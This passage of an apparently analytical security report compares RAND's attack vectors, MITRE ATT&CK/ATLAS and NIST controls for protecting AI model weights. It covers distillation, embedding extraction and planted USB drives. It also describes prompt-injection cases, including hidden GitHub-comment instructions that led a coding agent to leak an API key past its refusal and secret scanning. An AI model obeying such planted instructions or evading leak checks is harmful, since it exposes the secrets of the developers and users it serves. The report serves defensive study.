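Prompt-triggered code execution would have had a weaker match before version 20. In that version, MITRE added "AI-focused and AI-enabled Techniques", including techniques for prompt injection, and an entry for the AI-assisted breach of Mexican government systems.

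In its fact sheet, MITRE describes the techniques in ATLAS as complementary to those in ATT&CK. The two now overlap, since both cover prompt injection and attackers who use AI as a tool. One ATLAS case is about malware from the Russian group APT28 that used a language model to write its commands. For weight theft, a workable division is to use ATT&CK for the intrusion and ATLAS for anything the attacker does through a model's inputs or outputs.

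### Prompts that run code

A model only produces text, so a prompt can run code only if other software acts on that text. Microsoft's security researchers found an example in Semantic Kernel, the company's framework for building agents. An agent built with it could search a list of hotels. The search function inserted the user's text into a line of Python and executed it. The researchers wrote a "city name" that was actually a command, and the agent passed it to the search function. Microsoft has since fixed the flaw.

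The problem is common in this type of software. Another group of researchers found 20 flaws of this kind in 11 frameworks.

What the attacker gains depends on where the code runs. MathGPT, a website that answered maths questions, had GPT-3 write a Python program for each question and then ran it. In 2023, a researcher used prompts to make the program reveal the site's GPT-3 API key. The key let its holder use GPT-3 at the site's expense, but the weights were on OpenAI's servers, which the site's machine couldn't read. The danger to weights is greater when a developer runs tools that execute model-written code inside its own research cluster.

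An attacker may not need to run any code. In 2026, Microsoft's researchers hid instructions in a GitHub comment that Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, would read during an automated job. The agent opened a file containing the job's secrets and revealed an API key. The researchers had instructed it to omit the key's recognisable first characters, so neither the model's refusal nor GitHub's scanner for leaked secrets prevented this. Anthropic blocked the attack six days after Microsoft reported it.

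As with CamoLeak, RAND's list leaves this attack out because no attacker's code ran, while ATLAS includes it as a case study.

### Recovering weights from answers

RAND uses "model extraction" to mean recovering a model's actual weights. The main success so far has been recovering the embedding matrices of several OpenAI models. These matrices connect a model's internal numbers to the tokens it reads and writes.

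The method relies on a property of the model's last layer. To choose its next token, a language model condenses the text so far into a list of numbers, then multiplies that list by a matrix to get a score for every token it knows:

s = W × h

Here *h* is the internal list, *W* the matrix of weights and *s* the list of scores. In a hypothetical model with 10,000 internal numbers and 100,000 tokens, each answer involves 100,000 scores. These scores can vary in only 10,000 independent ways because they all come from the 10,000 internal numbers.

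An attacker can find the size of the internal list by collecting the scores for slightly more than 10,000 different prompts and counting those independent patterns. The patterns also reveal *W* multiplied by another matrix, which the attacker doesn't know. The attack requires the service to disclose scores, directly or indirectly. A provider can make the attack much harder by returning only text, but some customers use the scores.

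In this example, *W* contains a billion weights. If the whole model has a trillion, the attacker has recovered 0.1% of it and can't run that part on its own. The same method doesn't work on the earlier layers, because their results pass through further steps that are not simple multiplication. RAND's experts may have disagreed so widely about extraction partly because recovering one layer is fairly easy, but nobody has shown how to recover a whole frontier model.

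ATLAS and RAND use "extraction" differently. In MITRE's *Extract AI Model*, the attacker collects a model's answers and trains a separate model to imitate it, which RAND calls distillation. A company that looked up "extraction" in both catalogues could therefore prepare for the wrong attack, and should agree on a meaning with other organizations before comparing incidents with them.

### Distillation on a large scale

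Distillation worked on commercial services well before the current disputes. In 2020, researchers at Berkeley sent sentences to public translation services, including Google's, and trained their own model on the translations. Their model translated nearly as well as the best commercial systems. They also used the copy to design misleading sentences that fooled the real services.

The campaigns against language models are much larger. According to the ATLAS case study, Anthropic reported in February 2026 that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax had used about 24,000 accounts to send Claude 16 million queries. The companies allegedly targeted Claude's abilities in coding, reasoning and using tools and computers.

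That averages about 670 queries per account, which an ordinary business customer might also send. A per-account limit would do little unless it were low enough to annoy real customers, so the provider has to notice that thousands of accounts are working together.

Limits on outgoing data wouldn't help much either. If the answers averaged 1,000 tokens, at about four bytes per token, all 16 million answers would total 64 gigabytes, or about 3% of the size of a two-terabyte model. All of that data would also be answers the service was built to send.

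The case study relies on Anthropic, which competes with the companies it accuses. The number of queries also measures how hard those companies tried, not how much they gained. To judge the gain, an outsider would have to compare the resulting models with versions trained without Claude's answers, which only the accused companies could build.

### Is distillation theft of weights?

MITRE's *AI Intellectual Property Theft* treats exfiltrating a model and imitating it through queries alike, describing the thief in both cases as having unlimited use of the service without paying. The developer may not care much how a competitor got a model that does the same work. Even perfect security for the weights is worth less if rivals can reproduce the model from outside through distillation.

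But getting an equivalent model doesn't by itself count as stealing weights. ATLAS has a case study of researchers at Brown University who rebuilt OpenAI's GPT-2 in 2019, before OpenAI had released the full version. They used published descriptions and public data, and took nothing from OpenAI's systems. Their model performed about as well on most tests, but nobody would say they had stolen GPT-2's weights.

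MITRE's phrase "unlimited use" also overstates what distillation provides. A person with the original weights has all of the model's abilities, including ones nobody has thought to test. A distilled model may be better than the original at some tasks and much worse at others.

ATLAS also includes a case, "LLMjacking", in which criminals use models without possessing them. They run the models with stolen cloud credentials, which researchers estimated could cost the victim up to $46,000 a day. The criminals get the real model's full abilities but lose access as soon as the victim cancels the credentials, whereas a distiller's imitation keeps working.

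I think distillation is better described as taking a model's abilities than as stealing its weights. RAND can still reasonably include it, since a developer planning its defences needs to consider both. But the developer should make a specific team responsible for distillation, probably the one that monitors customer accounts. It also should not treat a high security level for its weights as evidence that it can stop distillers.

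## From a list of attacks to requirements and detection

A developer working from RAND's list produces requirements, such as who may enter a room or how many layers must protect the weights, while a security team working from ATT&CK mostly produces alerts and tests of whether they work.

### From a score to a security level

RAND's starting rule puts a defence against an attack vector in the lowest security level whose matching attackers score above 1 for that vector. Suppose a vector scores 1, 1, 1, 3 and 5 for OC1 to OC5. The defence goes into SL4 and also SL5, because each level includes all the measures from the levels below.

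Eight of the vectors are feasible only for OC4 or OC5 attackers, so only developers aiming for SL4 or SL5 need the measures that those eight alone require. RAND warns that many companies may not have considered these vectors at all.

The rule determines when a developer needs a defence, but not how strong it should be. Scores of 2 and 5 have the same effect. When RAND revised the levels with experts, it also considered how measures interact and the need for several layers of defence.

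### A planted USB drive

In one of RAND's vectors, the malicious placement of portable devices, an attacker leaves a USB drive, hard drive or cable in an office, lift or car park, perhaps marked with the company's logo or an employee's name. Someone finds it and plugs it in to see whose it is. In 2024, an $80 drive could type commands as if it were a keyboard. RAND considers the attack fairly easy, and likely to work unless the company has a clear rule against untrusted devices or, more reliably, sets its computers to reject or report them.

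RAND's overview of its benchmarks includes these relevant measures:

- **SL1 and SL2:** security training, first for new staff and then periodically for everyone.
- **SL3:** routine sweeps of the data centre for unauthorised devices, and 802.1x, a standard that makes a device identify itself before it joins a network.
- **SL4:** a ban on unauthorised devices, and on any devices near the weights.
- **SL5:** rigorous device inspections, with most communication disabled in hardware.

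The scoring rule doesn't fully explain this list. Under that rule, an attack this easy should require a defence at a low security level, but the first measure aimed specifically at unauthorised devices comes at SL3. The overview groups measures by subject, such as weight storage or personnel, so readers have to work out which attack vector each measure addresses.

A team using ATT&CK would start from Hardware Additions (T1200) and Replication Through Removable Media (T1091). For Hardware Additions, MITRE recommends blocking unknown devices on each computer and controlling which devices can join the network, and it suggests 802.1x for the network control. The detection strategy, DET0069, starts with Windows recognising a new external device.

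To put this into practice, the team still needs a list of approved devices, an alert for anything else, and someone to respond. It can then test this setup by leaving 20 harmless drives around the office and recording how many people plug one in, how many alerts appear, and how long the response takes. The test should include a drive that acts as a keyboard, because a rule that looks only for storage devices could miss it.

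| | RAND's list | ATT&CK |
|---|---|---|
| Main decision | Which class of attacker to stop | Which computers to monitor and which devices to approve |
| Result | Training, sweeps, bans and inspections | Blocking rules and alerts |
| Earliest chance to stop the attack | Before anyone picks up the drive | When someone plugs it in |
| Main gap | No instructions for writing the alert | No guidance on how much protection a given attacker calls for |

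The developer needs both the sweep and the alert, because a sweep can miss a drive in an engineer's pocket, and an alert may come too late if the drive types its commands within seconds. 802.1x, the measure the two routes share, would do little here because the drive connects to a laptop already allowed on the network.

### Coverage as a measure of security

Companies often measure their detection by counting the ATT&CK techniques for which they have at least one rule. ATT&CK describes what attackers do, so it is sensible to expect a team that can detect more of its techniques to catch more attackers. The count also reveals gaps, such as having no alerts for exfiltration.

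In *How does Endpoint Detection use the MITRE ATT&CK Framework?*, Virkud, Inam and colleagues at the University of Illinois tested whether coverage is a good measure of security. They collected the detection rules of three commercial products in October 2022 and compared them with version 11 of ATT&CK, which had 191 techniques. They then recalculated coverage using only the rules that the vendors rated high or critical.

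| Product | Rules | Techniques covered | Covered by rules rated high or critical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carbon Black | 867 | 55% | 46% (by severity) |
| Splunk | 911 | 52% | 25% (by risk) |
| Elastic | 473 | 48% | 26% (by risk) |

The last column can't be used to compare products fairly, because Carbon Black rates severity rather than risk. But for Splunk and Elastic, about half of the coverage came from rules that analysts are less likely to act on. Sigma, a set of 2,195 rules written by volunteers, covered 79% of techniques, and its coverage also fell without the less critical rules.

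For 53 of the techniques, none of the three commercial products had a ready-made rule labeled with that technique. The researchers read MITRE's descriptions to work out why. For 21 techniques, they judged that the suggested detection method would not work well, often because it would raise too many false alarms. Others took place outside the monitored computers. Hardware Additions, which includes planting a device, was one of the 53, because software on a computer may not detect what happens in its hardware.

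The products also labelled the same threats differently. Of the 37 threats that at least two products named in their rules, 19 had no technique label in common between any two products, and only one had identical labels. Elastic and Splunk looked for the same unusual use of nslookup, a program that looks up internet addresses, but Elastic labelled it as command and control and Splunk labelled it as exfiltration. At an AI developer, the Splunk label could lead staff to check whether weights had been taken, while the Elastic label would suggest to them that an intruder was still sending commands.

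This disagreement is not necessarily a flaw, because a malware program can do many things and two vendors may have written rules for different parts of its behaviour. One MITRE staff member told the researchers that varied labels could even be a good thing. They are more of a problem when someone adds them up into a score.

These figures are now out of date. ATT&CK has grown to 227 techniques, and MITRE has replaced its old detection advice with more specific strategies. If Carbon Black had kept rules for the same 105 techniques, its coverage would have fallen from 55% to 46%, even though it could detect just as much as before.

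The main problem with coverage scores is the same in every version. A score counts each technique once, but attackers can carry out one technique in many ways, and a single rule may detect only one of them. Carbon Black had 142 rules for running malicious code through trusted Windows programs, while about a tenth of techniques had just one rule.

MITRE warns users not to shout "Bingo" when they have covered a technique. But a company that assesses cyber risk told the researchers that some of its customers thought 90% coverage meant they were "90% secure". A team can avoid this mistake by using coverage to find gaps, then judging its defences by whether they detect realistic attacks.

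### The same problem with RAND's vectors

A developer could have a measure against each of the 38 vectors and still lose its weights, because some of the measures might be weak and a thief can combine vectors in many ways. Covering every vector therefore doesn't show that the whole system would withstand a long campaign.

RAND's method partly addresses this. Its benchmarks call for defence in depth, with two independent layers at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. The experts also reviewed each benchmark as a whole, which gave them a chance to notice problems that a vector-by-vector rule would miss.

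Both answers have limits. The developer has to show that its layers are independent, and expert review is least reassuring at SL4 and SL5, where the experts disagreed most. RAND describes the benchmarks as "neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime" and acknowledges that a prescriptive framework can distract an organisation from its own needs.

Attacking the whole system is a more direct test. Nevo proposes quarterly "live-fire" exercises against strategically important AI systems, led by the NSA, US Cyber Command and the CIA. The teams would use zero-days, physical intrusion, social engineering and insiders' credentials, and the developer would have to quickly fix any critical flaws they found.

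Such exercises would test combinations that no list contains, but a single exercise that found no route to the weights would prove little. If each exercise independently had a 30% chance of finding a particular route, one exercise would miss it 70% of the time. The probability that at least one of four exercises would find it is 1 − 0.7⁴, or about 76%. Changing the team between exercises also matters, because the same people may keep missing the same route.

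### The SL5 Standard

Thiergart and colleagues organised their 2026 draft by controls rather than attacks. A control is a safeguard, such as requiring two people to approve an action. The draft is an overlay on Special Publication 800-53, a large catalogue of controls from the US standards agency NIST. An overlay keeps the catalogue's text and adds guidance for a particular use. For example, NIST's control on entrance vestibules lets each organisation choose where to put them, and the draft specifies every entrance and exit of the rooms where staff handle protected information.

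This format suits companies that already follow NIST's catalogue, because they can see what SL5 would add. The draft has 43 controls in ten families. The largest are system and communications protection, with 11, and supply chain risk management, with nine. One of the nine, on keeping an inventory of suppliers, comes from a companion NIST publication.

The 43 are only part of what SL5 would require. The task force wants developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to switch to it within six months of deciding to, so it began with measures that take years to prepare. Later versions will build on Impact Level 6, a US Defense Department standard for systems that hold classified information.

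The draft's threat model lists its attack vectors in one sentence: insider threats, supply chain compromise, physical intrusion, network exploitation, side-channel attacks, and inputs designed to compromise AI systems. The first five correspond roughly to parts of RAND's list, but the last goes beyond it. Thiergart and colleagues cite RAND for the term SL5 but don't link any control to one of RAND's 38 vectors or to an ATT&CK technique.

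Some of the reasoning is still easy to follow. The vestibules stop people from following an employee through a door, and a pair of network encryptors from different suppliers protects against a flaw in one supplier's product. But ten of the 43 controls mainly refer the reader to NIST's supply chain guidance. An auditor couldn't tell from the draft whether extortion, for example, had been considered and the insider controls judged sufficient.

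The draft has no control from NIST's media protection family, which covers USB drives. That makes sense for a document about slow measures, since a company can ban unapproved drives in a week. But staff in these buildings would routinely use drives for large transfers between sites. A developer that treated the draft as complete would lack a rule for telling its own drives from one an attacker had planted.

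### A mapping between the three

A published mapping could connect each RAND vector to the ATT&CK techniques that help detect it and the NIST controls that help prevent it. Some of its rows might look like this:

| RAND vector | ATT&CK version 20 | Relevant NIST controls |
|---|---|---|
| Planted portable devices | Full match: T1091, T1200 | MP-7 Media Use |
| Bribes and cooperation | Partial match: T1586, T1204 | AC-3(2) Dual Authorization; PM-12 Insider Threat Program |
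| Side channels | No match | PE-19(1), on emissions |
| Penetrating hardware protections | No match | SR-9 Tamper Resistance and Detection |

With this mapping, defenders would see where they can't rely on detection, as with side channels and attacks on protected chips. They could focus on prevention there, since NIST has a control for each. An auditor could check that every vector has at least one control, and reuse evidence from a NIST assessment the company has already passed. It would also be easier to question a costly control that didn't seem to address any attack.

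Parts of this mapping already exist. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense links NIST controls to ATT&CK techniques, and its entries for Hardware Additions include AC-20, on the use of external systems, and AC-3, on enforcing access rules. MITRE ATT&CK's *Limit Hardware Installation* (2019), written for industrial systems, points to MP-7, which more closely fits a stray USB drive. For attacks on AI, MITRE's *SAFEAI Full Report* combines NIST's controls with a mapping to ATLAS.

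Other published mappings serve different purposes. The Cloud Security Alliance (2026) maps its AI controls to the EU AI Act, NIST's AI Risk Management Framework and ISO 42001. This mapping helps a company show that it complies with several sets of rules, but not that it has considered each way of stealing weights. RAND mapped its defences to NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, which is broader and less detailed than the 800-53 catalogue.

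NIST is also writing its own overlays. *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS* lists five planned use cases, including one for AI developers, and names model weights among the components to protect. The project's name referred to "AI systems" until October 2026, when NIST changed it to comply with an executive order. The *COSAiS Predictive AI annotated outline* (2026) assumes that an organisation already has the catalogue's moderate set of controls, a much lower starting point than Impact Level 6. A developer therefore couldn't treat NIST's overlay and the SL5 draft as interchangeable, even where both add guidance to the same control.

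None of these links RAND's 38 vectors, ATT&CK and the NIST catalogue, and there appears to be no published mapping that does. The task force would be well placed to write one, since it already uses RAND's levels and NIST's controls. It would have to name the ATT&CK version and recheck the links after each ATT&CK release. It would also need to record how much each control helps, because the existing link between AC-3 and Hardware Additions is labelled only "Protects". Without that detail, companies could start counting completed rows and treat the mapping as another coverage score.
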